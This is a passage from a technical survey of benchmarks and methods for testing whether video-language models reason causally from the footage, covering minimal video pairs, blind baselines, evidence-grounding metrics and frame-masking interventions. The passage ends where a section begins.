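Minimal pairs guard against answers based on prior knowledge as well as those based on habit. The two clips in a pair are nearly alike and share a question and a set of options, but have different right answers. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The table shows what different strategies score without the video when the options include both right answers.

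| Strategy without the video | Yes/no, single | Yes/no, pairs | Four options, single | Four options, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any option and repeat it for both clips | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Pick one of the pair's two right answers and repeat it | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess afresh each time among all options | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Guess afresh each time between the two right answers | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

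On yes/no pairs, suppose a blind model answers "yes" with probability p each time. It gets a pair right by answering "yes" for one particular clip and "no" for the other, which happens with probability p × (1 − p). This is at most 25%, when p = 1/2, and falls to 9% when p = 0.9. The maximum is also 25% on four-option pairs, because a blind model can at best rule out the two options that are wrong for both clips. If those two are easy to spot, the usual chance level of 6.25% is too low a baseline.

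The ceiling assumes that the model gets identical text for both clips. If the builder reorders the options so that the right answer is A both times, a model that always picks A gets the pair right. The order should stay the same within each pair and vary only between pairs.

A pair score also needs a correction for luck. If a model solves a share k of yes/no pairs and guesses at random on each clip in the rest, its expected pair score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to k = 20%. A model that gives both clips the same answer whenever it is unsure gets none of those pairs right by luck, so a score of 40% means it solved 40% of the pairs. Reporting how often a model gives both clips the same answer helps to distinguish these cases.

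Even good minimal pairs leave some shortcuts. Whether they block solutions based on appearance alone, as Wu and colleagues say they do, depends on the pair. If one clip shows a door opening and the other shows it closing, the last frame is enough to tell them apart. Pairs made by editing may also differ in blur or visible cuts. Even when a model answers correctly for both clips, we can't tell which part of each clip it used. *CaST-Bench* addresses this by requiring models to give the evidence.

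### CausalVQA

Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVQA*, combined several of these controls in a benchmark of real footage. The clips are first-person videos of activities such as basketball, rock climbing, cooking and bike repair, with an average length of about 25 seconds. Sixteen annotators wrote the questions, and the procedure then had five main steps:

1. A VLM and a language model write four wrong options that refer to things visible in the clip.
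2. The language model rewords the wrong options to make a second version of the question, with the options in a new order. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly.
3. Llama 3.1 70B answers both versions without the video. If it gets both right, the question goes. This removed about 39% of the questions.
4. Reviewers check for wrong answers, wrong time stamps and questions that don't need the video. This step removed 53% of the remaining items.
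5. Fifteen people answer each version. If their most common answer differs from the stored one, the question goes, which removed another 14%.

Because step 3 requires two right answers, the filter discards fewer good questions after lucky guesses. Two independent guesses among five options would both be right only 4% of the time, so luck explains little of the 39%.

The two versions share the same video and the same right answer, however, so they are not a minimal pair. A model can get both right without the video by relying on what usually happens. The pairs test whether rewording changes a model's answer, and models score 10 to 12 points lower when they have to get both versions right.

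The wording of the correct answer also stays the same while all the wrong options change. Anyone who sees both versions can pick it out without the video, so an evaluator must never show a model both at once. The example that Foss and colleagues print has a further cue, because all four wrong options give a purpose, such as moving backward "to create space", while the correct one just says that the person will turn right next.

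The final benchmark has 793 questions in two versions each.

| Question type | What it asks | Questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the clip shows | 288 | 90.6% | 76.0% | 59.6% |
| Planning | Steps towards a goal, or reasons for an action | 141 | 84.0% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| Anticipation | What happens next | 208 | 83.5% | 45.2% | 39.3% |
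| Counterfactual | What could have happened if something had been different | 89 | 76.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% |
| Hypothetical | What else could happen in this scenario | 67 | 75.9% | 52.2% | 39.5% |
| All | | 793 | 84.8% | 61.7% | 50.8% |

The six models trail people by 44 points on anticipation questions and 36 on hypothetical ones. The gap is 30 points on counterfactual questions and 31 on descriptive ones, so these scores don't show a special weakness in counterfactual reasoning. There are only 67 hypothetical questions, so a single model's score on them has a margin of error of about 12 points. The human scores are also somewhat inflated, because step 5 deleted the questions that most people got wrong.

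Foss and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining what they see with knowledge of the physical world. Sparse sampling may explain part of the weakness on anticipation, since a basketball player's next move can depend on the last half second. Gemini and GPT-4o received ten frames, or one every two and a half seconds in an average clip, while people saw the whole clip.

The question types don't correspond neatly to causal levels either. One printed "counterfactual" question asks whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away, which a model can answer by finding a second ball. A "hypothetical" question asks whether enough of an ingredient is left for another drink. Foss and colleagues acknowledge that a strong model or a person can answer some questions from a single frame, because the end of a clip often predicts the next action.

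These scores date from June 2025, and Gemini ran with its "thinking" features off, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* grades new submissions against private answers, so the answers are less likely to leak into training data. Builders who grade this way should also submit a text-only run to get a current blind baseline.

### Pairs of videos with different answers

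*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) contains 500 pairs of short natural videos with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the man eats then watches TV" and "the man watches TV then eats". For the text score, the model is given one video and chooses between the two captions, and must be right for both videos. For the video score, it is given one caption and chooses between the two videos, and must be right for both captions. The group score requires all four answers to be right. Guessing each answer independently gives 25% on the text and video scores and 6.25% on the group score.

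GPT-4o's text and video scores were about 50%, compared with about 90% for people. Zhang, Cai and Lee call the pairs "temporal counterfactuals", but both videos in a pair show things that happened, and none of the questions are about what would have happened otherwise. They chose natural videos over reversed or spliced ones because models can tell the unnatural ones apart more easily.

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). Its 55,000 questions about the physical world come from nine sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and intuitive-physics tests. Each clip has a visually similar partner with the same question and the opposite answer. When the benchmark came out, the best open model got 40.2% of the pairs right, compared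 with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. By the correction above, that model really solved between 20% and 40% of the pairs.

Kim and colleagues published newer scores for open models in November 2026. V-JEPA-LM is their own system.

| Model | MVP, pairs | Vinoground, text score | Vinoground, video score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8% | 51.0% | 35.0% |
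| PLM-8B | 49.0% | 63.4% | 44.8% |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4 billion parameters | 58.1% | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| V-JEPA-LM, 8 billion parameters (Qwen3 version) | 58.1% | 75.2% | 38.6% |
| People | 92.9% | about 90% | about 90% |

The larger V-JEPA-LM model does far worse than the smaller one on the video score but about as well on the text score. The video score may depend on more than understanding the events, because the model also has to compare two clips without mixing them up. The table includes only small models, so it doesn't show what the best commercial systems can do.

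DyBench, which Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, makes its 1,507 pairs by editing:

- **Reversible dynamics:** one clip plays forwards and the other backwards, so that opening a box becomes closing it.
- **Moving direction:** one clip is a mirror image of the other, sometimes also reversed, and the question is which way something moves.
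- **Event sequence:** two pieces of footage appear in opposite orders, and the question is which event came first.

Du and colleagues then ran the cheaper controls on the finished pairs.

| Input and scoring | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video, single clips | 82.2% | 63.7% | 68.2% | 35.1% |
| Full video, pairs | 71.7% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 13.3% |
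| Shuffled frames, pairs | 7.7% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| One random frame, pairs | 6.8% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Text only, pairs | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 13.3% |

Pair scores fall below chance with all three restricted inputs, as expected when a model repeats its answer within a pair. The text-only scores are slightly above zero because some pairs list the options in different orders. These results are strong evidence that the models' full scores depend on the video and its frame order, but weaker evidence that the models follow motion, because a random frame is the easiest version of the single-frame control for a benchmark to pass. A model that is shown someone slicing a tomato and knows this is the last frame can infer that slicing came second.

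Both models also did worse on the edited clips than on the originals, a gap that a test using only ordinary clips would miss. GPT-5.1 got 76.7% of the original clips right, which implies that it got only about 51% of the edited copies right. For Gemini the figures are 88.3% and about 76%. The models may favor the direction in which events usually run, or they may do worse because the edited footage looks odd. Direction is the hardest of the three tasks. Gemini solved 92.3% of the reversible pairs but 36.8% of the direction pairs, and GPT-5.1 solved only 9.6% of the direction pairs.

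### The same idea with still images

Image benchmarks can change either the question or the picture while keeping the other fixed. C-VQA, a 2023 dataset, changes the question. Zhang and colleagues added "if" clauses to questions about 3,144 photographs and made another 3,000 items with computer-drawn flowers and dots. Some of the clauses for photographs change a count directly ("if two were added"), some change it indirectly (if the television were off, the cats on its screen would disappear), and others reverse a yes/no answer. ChatGPT proposed most of the clauses, and people checked them.

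ViperGPT, a system that writes small programs to answer visual questions, fell from 83.8% to 71.4% on the direct counts, which mostly add simple arithmetic. It fell from 78.6% to 30.2% on the indirect counts, which require working out what the change would affect.

For the yes/no items, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT flip the original answer first and then write a clause to justify it. A model that ignores the clause therefore gets the new question wrong whenever it got the original right. VisProg, another program-writing system, scored 75.4% on the original yes/no questions and 29.5% on the changed ones, close to the 24.6% expected if it ignored every clause. But a model that reads only the text may do well. One question, for example, asks whether a cat would be asleep if someone woke it up, which can be answered without the photograph.

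*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, which pairs ordinary images with 1,469 altered ones that contradict an expectation, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings or a changed logo. A model that answers from general knowledge does well on the original and fails on the altered image. GPT-5's score dropped from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 81.3% to 31.6%.

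Each altered image has a stored "expected" answer, which describes what such objects normally look like. GPT-5 gave this answer in 51.3% of cases and a different wrong answer in only 2.0%. But the prompts in the main test state the usual fact before asking the question, which probably makes this error more frequent than in ordinary use. Traces of image editing could also affect the results.

PriVE-Bench is "counterfactual" in the sense that its images contradict general knowledge, but its questions only ask what the images show. C-VQA asks what would be different, but its wording can reveal the answer. A test of counterfactual reasoning about images needs an "if" clause whose effect depends on the picture, and two pictures in which that clause has different effects. The television clause would meet these requirements if a second photograph showed real cats sitting in front of the screen.

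### CausalPool: counterfactuals without the facts?

In *CausalPool*, Cui (2025) tested whether a model that learns to answer counterfactual questions about a scene also learns to see what happened in it. It seems it should, because working out what a ball would have done at twice the speed requires knowing its original speed and path. Cui used a physics engine to make 16,384 clips of a single ball on a pool table. The questions ask what happened, what will happen next, or what would have happened if the ball had started at a different position or velocity. Cui then trained separate copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, each on one kind of question.

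| Training | Counterfactual questions | Descriptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| None | about 27% | about 38% |
| Descriptive questions only | 38% | 84% |
| Counterfactual questions only | 70% | 45% |

Training on counterfactual questions raised the model's score on those questions by 43 points, but its score on descriptions by only about 7. In one example, the trained model correctly predicted the path the ball would take if its velocity were reversed, but also described a collision with the wall that never happened. Cui calls the model a "blind simulator" because it has learned to infer a likely outcome from the wording of a change without using the video.

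The scores alone don't establish that the model answers counterfactual questions without relying on the video. The direct test is to withhold the video from the trained model, but Cui does not report a score for this. If the model still scored close to 70%, it would not be relying on the video. If its score fell to around 25%, it must have been using the video for its counterfactual answers, however badly it described the clips.

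Whether a model could plausibly score 70% without the video depends on what information the questions include. If a question states the ball's full new position and velocity, a model can work out the path from the text. If it says only that the speed doubles, the outcome depends on a starting speed and direction that are visible only in the clip. A blind model could then guess from typical outcomes, such as more wall collisions at higher speeds, but 70% would be surprisingly high unless some answers were much more common than others.

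A mismatch between the two question formats could produce the same pattern. Training on a single format often makes a model worse at following another, even when it has the information needed to answer. In the project's code repository, scottctd's *Causal Pool*, questions can have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it matches the full set. If the two question types differ in how many options are usually correct, a model trained on one could lose points on the other by selecting the wrong number of options.

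The results in the other direction support this suspicion. The model trained on descriptions answered 84% of description questions correctly, so it could evidently process the clips, but it gained only 11 points on counterfactual questions. Transfer was weak both ways, as one would expect from training on one format, though a description-trained model may also be unable to simulate events.

The two tasks may also rely on different parts of the video. A model needs the ball's position and motion in the first few frames to predict its path after a change, but it has to follow the ball to the end to describe what happened. A model that looked only at the start and simulated the rest would still be using the video, but it could do poorly on descriptions if it had never learned to apply its simulation to the original shot.

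A question with no real change, such as "What would have happened if the ball had started with the same velocity?", would help to decide between these explanations. The right answer is what happened in the clip, but the question keeps the format the model trained on. A high score would point to a format problem. A low score, along with a high text-only score on the ordinary counterfactual questions, would confirm the blind simulator. The builder could also ask the same question about two clips with different starting speeds and different outcomes.

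### Training on altered clips

Pairs of clips can also be used for training. Du and colleagues used them in CRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries several answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. CRPO adds a mirrored or reversed copy of each training video, and a text-only model first judges whether the change should alter the answer. On the original, the model being trained is rewarded for the right answer. On the copy, it is rewarded for the same answer if the answer should not change, and for any other answer if it should. Nobody has to label the copies, but when the answer should change, the reward does not distinguish the right new answer from other wrong ones.

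The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, and after CRPO.

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyBench, all pairs | 50.4% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| Reversible dynamics, pairs | 70.8% | 71.8% | 81.5% |
| Moving direction, pairs | 18.2% | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Event sequence, pairs | 59.7% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| TimeBlind, another paired benchmark | 27.8% | 30.5% | 36.0% |
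| VideoMME, general questions | 64.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| MVBench, general questions | 68.7% | 69.1% | 69.7% |

The gain on event sequence is the best evidence of transfer, because CRPO never trains on reordered segments. But ordinary training produces more than half of that gain. CRPO improves TimeBlind scores more than ordinary training does, but it barely changes scores on the general benchmarks. Direction scores hardly improve either, although mirroring is one of the two training changes. This is probably because mirroring changed the right answer for only about 6% of the training videos, so the model had little practice with such cases.

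V-JEPA-LM starts from a different diagnosis, that information from the video reaches the language model but nothing in the training requires using it. Its encoder, V-JEPA, learned from video alone by predicting hidden parts of clips. Kim and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect differences in playback speed from the encoder's output with 86.7% accuracy, yet a VLM trained on captions and ordinary questions scored 33.7% on the same three-way items, which is chance level.

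The researchers therefore added 509,000 questions about altered clips, about 6% of the training samples. The alterations include reversal, mirroring, changes of speed, repeated actions and physically impossible events. After training with these questions, the VLM's score on the speed items rose to 92.8%. The 2-billion-parameter model's average score across twelve benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 66.0. Adding only questions about the direction of time, with the same weight in training, produced no such gain.

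The gains transfer to fairly specific skills. On existing benchmarks, the added questions had raised scores partway through training from 32.4% to 65.3% for speed questions and from 59.7% to 63.3% for direction questions. General knowledge scores stayed about the same. On NExT-QA, which Kim and colleagues included for causal and temporal reasoning, the finished models have no advantage. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 79.3%, against 80.9% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 85.1% for Molmo2-4B.

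In another experiment, Kim and colleagues removed the parts of the 2-billion-parameter model's visual input that carry information about speed. Accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, but accuracy on NExT-QA fell only from 74.0% to 73.2%, the same drop as when they removed a random part of equal size. Either the model doesn't use information about speed when it reasons about causes, or NExT-QA rarely requires it. In both cases, the gains in motion sensitivity are not evidence of better causal reasoning.

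Sensitivity to motion still helps with causal questions, since a model that can't tell a bump from a near miss can't know whether the dog knocked over the cup. But the training pairs reward the model for noticing the bump, not for working out what would have happened without it. To test whether the model responds to the cause of the fall or to any visible change, a builder can ask which way the dog runs and whether it knocked over the cup in three clips: the original, a mirrored copy, and one in which the dog misses the table and a child pulls the cloth. For the mirrored copy, the model should change its answer about direction but not its answer about the cup. For the third clip, its answer about the cup should change.

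## Checking that the answer rests on the right evidence

A model that uses the clip can still rely on the wrong part of it. In the kitchen video, it might name the dog as the cause because the last frame shows a dog beside a broken cup, without having detected the bump. *SER* (2026) describes a real case in which two models correctly answered that an adult leans on a chair while a gymnast performs. An accuracy score counts both answers as correct, even though one of the models, Open-o3-Video, cited moments near the end of the clip, after the gymnast had finished.

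Researchers check whether an answer rests on the right evidence in two ways. They can ask the model to point to its evidence and compare that with what people marked, or they can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. The first method shows only what the model cites, so the second is needed to test whether the answer depends on that evidence.

### CaST-Bench: locating causes and effects

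*CaST-Bench* has 2,066 questions about 1,015 clips, which last about 14 seconds on average and show several people doing different things. Each question comes with a causal chain, a list of the people and objects that make up the cause and the effect, with the times and places where they appear. Its designers built the questions in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro described what each tracked person or object does, and seven annotators corrected the descriptions.
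2. Gemini wrote questions, answers and chains of one to five pieces of evidence. A program then added a box around each person or object for every second, using existing tracking data.
3. Language models helped to write five wrong options. One is plausible from the question alone, one comes from something irrelevant in the clip, and three are near misses that change a detail of another option.
4. The designers deleted questions that a language model could answer without the video, and then those that a VLM could answer with all the evidence boxes blacked out. After a human review, 40% of the questions remained.

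The scoring uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two spans or boxes divided by everything they cover together. For one person or object, tIoU compares the cited and marked times, and vIoU multiplies tIoU by the average overlap of the boxes during the shared time. A program pairs cited items with marked ones, starting with the highest vIoU, and computes:

IM-tIoU = sum of tIoU over the pairs / number of marked people and objects

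IM-vIoU = sum of vIoU over the pairs / number of marked people and objects

An answer is *faithful* if it is right and IM-vIoU is at least 0.1. It is *spurious* if it is right but every cited item has a vIoU below 0.1. The faithful and spurious rates are shares of all questions.

In one item, a person in a black jacket walks towards the path of a silver car and stops as the car passes. The question is what would have happened if the person had not looked ahead, and the stored answer is that they would have walked into the path of the moving car. The marked evidence is the person from 0:01 to 0:08 and the car from 0:01 to 0:05. Suppose a model answers correctly, cites the person from 0:03 to 0:08 and leaves out the car. The person's tIoU is 5/7, or 0.71, and the car's is 0, so IM-tIoU is 0.71/2 = 0.36, and the verdict then depends on the boxes.

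| Average overlap of the boxes | vIoU for the person | IM-vIoU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.14 | Faithful |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Spurious |

The first answer counts as faithful even though the model never pointed to the car. The last counts as spurious, but the model may have attended to the right person and drawn an inaccurate box, since a box with the right centre but three times the correct width and height has an overlap of only 0.11. Another problem with the item is that one of the "wrong" options says the person would have walked directly into the path of the silver car, which is the moving car.

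| Model | Right answers | IM-tIoU | IM-vIoU | Faithful | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 21.5% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 26.6% | 4.3% | 12.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3% | 11.2% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 42.3% |
| InternVL-3.5-30B | 44.5% | 8.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 44.0% |

People answered 91.9% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.1% without the video, and random guessing would score 16.7%. All these models date from 2025. Gemini had the most correct answers, but GPT-5 had more faithful ones. *EG-VQA* (2026), which also scores answers and evidence together, found that some strong models' answers were better than their evidence too.

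The spurious rates probably overstate how many correct answers lack supporting evidence. Scores fall steeply from IM-tIoU to IM-vIoU, so many models found roughly the right moment but got the boxes wrong. In one printed example, an InternVL model kept repeating the same coordinates. The designers acknowledge that a model may identify the right evidence but be unable to express it. Letting models choose among numbered objects would remove much of this difficulty.

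Another experiment gave the models the correct chain, with descriptions of the evidence but without statements that revealed the answer. Gemini's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 75.6%, and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 71.9%. The designers conclude that building the chain is a main bottleneck. But the descriptions also correct anything the models misperceived, and both models still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

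### CausalStep: hiding what comes later

A model that has seen a later event in a video, such as a broken cup, can use it to guess what an earlier commotion led to. *CausalStep* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by showing each video in causally linked segments. The benchmark has 100 videos, which average about seven minutes and nearly nine segments each, and 1,852 questions with eight options each.

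The model first answers a question about what segment 1 shows. If it is right, it receives segments 1 and 2 along with its earlier answer, and has to explain how segment 1 led to segment 2. This continues until a mistake breaks the chain, and the model then starts again with a descriptive question about the segment where it failed. The published pseudocode skips to the next segment instead, so anyone repeating the test has to choose between the two procedures. Later answers in an unbroken chain earn more points. The wrong options represent typical errors, such as confusing the order of events, blaming the wrong cause or misidentifying an object.

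OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, completed 51% of the videos without a mistake, compared with 79% for people. On causal questions outside a chain, it scored 39.8% and people scored 76.8%. Yet its chains broke only 1.69 times per video, which implies that it answered at least four in five questions correctly when it worked through a video in order. The added context evidently helped a great deal, but it included both the previous segment and the text of the previous correct answer. Testing the model with the segment but without the answer would show which one mattered.

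The 39.8% is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues define the test as showing only the current segment but later describe it as showing a pair. If the model saw only the current segment, its footage usually didn't include the cause. Their main results also don't include a score without video, so they don't show how much the models relied on the segments.

### REVEAL: does the model use the video at all?

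In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on clips that conflict with what the prompt's wording or general knowledge suggests. In one test, a self-described expert makes a false claim about the video and asks whether it is true. In another, the question stays the same, but the segments of a cooking video appear in an unusual order, or a black or unrelated video replaces them. A third test adds shuffled frames and long cuts.

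| What the model has to do | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a false claim about the clip | 89.6% | 78.9% | 48.1% | 38.6% |
| Report that a black video shows nothing | 100% | 8.5% | 56.3% | 14.9% |
| Follow the order shown in a reordered recipe | 94.9% | 69.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| Notice shuffled frames or cuts | 97.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

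Gemini and GPT-5-nano rank in opposite orders in the second and third rows. Gemini usually failed to report that a black video showed nothing, but it followed the real footage of reordered recipes fairly well. A black-video test alone would therefore be a poor guide to how much these two models use real footage.

A fourth test replaces each frame with four copies, each showing a different quarter of it. Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, although the four copies together contain the whole picture. The models could decline to answer, which may explain some of the drop. In the fifth test, which covers camera movement, the models scored 10% to 20% and people scored 98%.

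Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish visual signals that a model never captures from those that it captures and then overrides. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a simple classifier could tell forward clips from reversed ones with 73% accuracy using the vision encoder's output, but with only 51% to 53% accuracy using the late layers of the language model, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For four kinds of camera movement, the classifier reached only 39% at the encoder, against 25% for guessing. Better encoders might fix the problem with camera movement, but not the one with clip direction. A drop in the classifier's accuracy does not prove that the information is gone, because it may remain in a form that the classifier cannot read.

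### Changing one part of the clip

Most of these tests alter the whole clip. To find out which part an answer rests on, a researcher removes, blacks out or replaces the segment that shows the cause, then does the same to an equally long irrelevant segment of the same clip. The second edit is a control, because almost any damage to a clip can change a model's answer. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026) uses this comparison to check a benchmark's labels, pixelating the marked evidence in some runs and random regions in others. The same comparison works for an agent if the researcher edits tool results instead of video segments.

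Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, apply this method to models that say when an event happens. In one clip, a person fixes a doorknob from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. The researchers keep the correct answer fixed and measure how probable the model finds it, since a newly generated answer could change by chance. With ℓ for the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answer's tokens, they compute:

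event drop = ℓ(original) − ℓ(event's frames blacked out)

control drop = ℓ(original) − ℓ(as many other frames blacked out)

evidence dependence = event drop − control drop

Six models trained for accuracy answered 9 to 20 percentage points more questions correctly than their common base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Allowing for variation between training runs, none depended more than the base model on the frames showing the event. Part of the gain came from answering without visual evidence. One model, fine-tuned on 2,400 examples, named a time for 78% of videos that were entirely black, compared with 12% for the base model.

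Jin and colleagues then trained models to depend on the evidence. When they rewarded only the event drop, the model learned to react to any edit, and its control drop rose to two thirds of its event drop. Adding the control to the training largely solved this. Blacking out the event then cut the model's accuracy from 52.3% to 8.7%, while blacking out other frames did not lower it. If a benchmark had reported only the event drop, the first model's sensitivity to any edit would have looked like reliance on the evidence.

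### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Evidence is *necessary* for a model's answer if the model no longer gives that answer when only that evidence is removed from the clip. It is *sufficient* if the model still gives the answer when only that evidence remains. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) defines a sufficient set of frames as one that preserves the probability the model assigned to its output on the full video.

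Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the full clips, and a researcher then repeats those questions with altered ones.

| What the model sees | Answers still right |
|---|---|
| Everything except the causal segment | 40 |
| Everything except an equally long irrelevant segment | 90 |
| Only the causal segment | 75 |
| Only an equally long irrelevant segment | 35 |
| No video | 30 |

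The causal segment's effect on necessity is 90 − 40 = 50 points, and its effect on sufficiency is 75 − 35 = 40 points. Without the control, the first figure would be 60, because removing any segment changes ten answers. Some of those ten may have been lucky guesses. The model still gets 40 answers right without the causal segment, partly because it can get 30 of them from the text alone (last row).

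Evidence can be sufficient without being necessary, as when the clip repeats the dog's bump in slow motion and the model can answer correctly from either version. It can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when the model needs one shot that shows the bump and another that shows nobody else touched the table. The same logic applies to backup causes, but there it concerns the events in the kitchen rather than the model's evidence.

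Jin and colleagues moved an event's frames to another part of the video and checked whether the model's answer moved with them. The answers of three publicly released models did so 15 to 21 points more often than the base model's. These models had become better at finding the event from its frames, but their confidence in the right answer did not depend on those frames any more than before.

### When the cited evidence makes no difference

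Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy combined pointing with intervention by blacking out the regions that their small models had cited in their own reasoning. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

| Region blacked out | CLEVRER | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Boxes of the same size elsewhere | 4.5% | 2.1% |
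| Every appearance of the people and objects named | not tested | 10.2% |
| Boxes of the same size elsewhere | not tested | 5.5% |

The cited boxes had little effect on the answers on NExT-QA, though many were in the right place. About 60% agreed with an object detector, compared with under 20% of random boxes. Checking only the citations would have made the answers look well grounded.

Redundancy explains part of this. The models had learned to cite about two frames, but the people and objects they named were visible on 14 of the 16. Blacking out every appearance of them had a much larger effect. When the cited box was black, the models usually cited another box on the same frame. A small effect can therefore mean either that the model never used the cited region or that it found the same information elsewhere.

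On CLEVRER, models that wrote no reasoning depended on the marked evidence about as much as models that did, so a large effect does not show that the written reasoning produced the answer. The reasoning may identify the evidence a model needs even if the model does not use that reasoning to reach its answer.

### Separating evidence inside the model

Du, Krim and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fine-Grained Evidence Disentanglement in VideoQA*, build these interventions into training. Their system, CREDiT, divides frames into small patches and sorts the patches' features, the numbers that represent them inside the network, into "causal" and "non-causal" groups. "Causal" here means relevant to the answer, whether or not the patch shows a cause. During training, CREDiT makes two kinds of change:

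- It keeps the causal features and replaces the others with noise or with features from another video. The model should still give the right answer.
- It keeps the non-causal features and replaces the causal ones. The model should then do no better than a guess from the question alone.

On NExT-GQA, a version of NExT-QA with marked time intervals, the system got 70.4% right from the causal features alone and 32.2% from the non-causal ones. The higher score is evidence that the causal features are sufficient for answering the questions. The drop without them suggests that they are also necessary, but it is partly due to training, which pushed answers from the non-causal features towards blind guesses.

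The sorting also happens after the network has mixed information across patches and frames, so a "causal" feature may contain evidence from a patch that the system discarded. Blacking out the discarded patches in the video before the network processes it would test whether the system's answers depend on them.

CREDiT answers questions much better than it locates the evidence for its answers. It gave a right answer with adequately located evidence on 27.9% of the questions, compared with 82.1% for people. With ordinary question-answering training, the same design scored only 6.1% on this measure, although its plain accuracy was just 2.9 points lower than CREDiT's. VideoChat-R1.5, which was trained with the marked intervals, reached 61.9%.

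### Masked clips are unusual clips

A black rectangle or a sudden gap rarely occurs in ordinary video, so a model may react to the damage itself. The control accounts for damage in general, but not for damage that looks stranger in one place than another. A black box over a person's face may be more disruptive than one over a wall, even if neither the face nor the wall matters to the question.

Blank videos also test something different from footage that lacks the answer. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of unanswerable questions when it had a natural video, but only 5.2% when it had none. A model's behaviour without a video is therefore a poor measure of whether it can recognise when a video provides too little evidence for an answer.

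The result also depends on the type of edit. The models that Jin and colleagues trained to depend on the event reacted strongly when its frames were blacked out, were replaced with frames from another video or had their patches scrambled, but only slightly when they were noisy or blurred. Researchers should therefore use several kinds of edit and report each separately. If a simulator or actors are available, a clip in which the dog misses the table is better than any mask, because it changes the cause and still looks natural.

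Even a model that passes all these checks may not distinguish a cause from something that merely happened first. Suppose a model attributes a fall to any dog that appears before it. The model can point to the dog, changes its answer when the dog is removed, and can give the same answer from the dog's segment alone. Its answer causally depends on the right part of the clip, but the model would pass the same checks if the dog had merely walked past and the answer were wrong.

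## CounterVQA examined from its labels to its scores

CounterVQA is a good benchmark to audit from start to finish because its designers published the prompts that produced its labels and questions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people cooking, repairing bikes, playing basketball and practising other skills. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues behind MECD.) Their paper, *CounterVQA*, appeared at a computer vision conference in June 2026 under the title *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*. According to its supplement, the benchmark has 3,987 questions about 712 videos. The videos average about 200 seconds.

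### Three levels of question

Every question asks whether something would still have happened without another event.

| Level | Example | Stored answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neighbouring events | Without pouring milk into the cup, would the person still have added hot water to the mug? | Yes | The events are adjacent but independent |
| 2. Chains | Without opening the drawer, would the person have put the cucumber into the bowl? | No | The bowl came out of the drawer |
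| 3. Events that never happened | Without opening the oven, would the person have finished cooking the egg? | Yes | Nobody opens the oven to cook the egg |

Level 3 questions set a condition that the video already meets, so they are not counterfactual in the usual sense. If nobody opened the oven, then "without opening the oven" describes the video itself, and the right answer is whatever the video shows. The hard part is noticing that a plausible event is missing.

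Chen and colleagues explain the oven example in two incompatible ways. In their figure, the answer is "yes" because the person cooks the egg without opening the oven. In their main text, the egg sits inside an oven that stays closed, so "no cooking occurred". The answer should then be "no", because the person never finished cooking the egg. Their definition of level 3 suggests a third response, recognising that the premise is invalid. A model that replied "nobody opened the oven, so the question doesn't apply" would meet the definition but might still be marked wrong.

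### Labels from common sense

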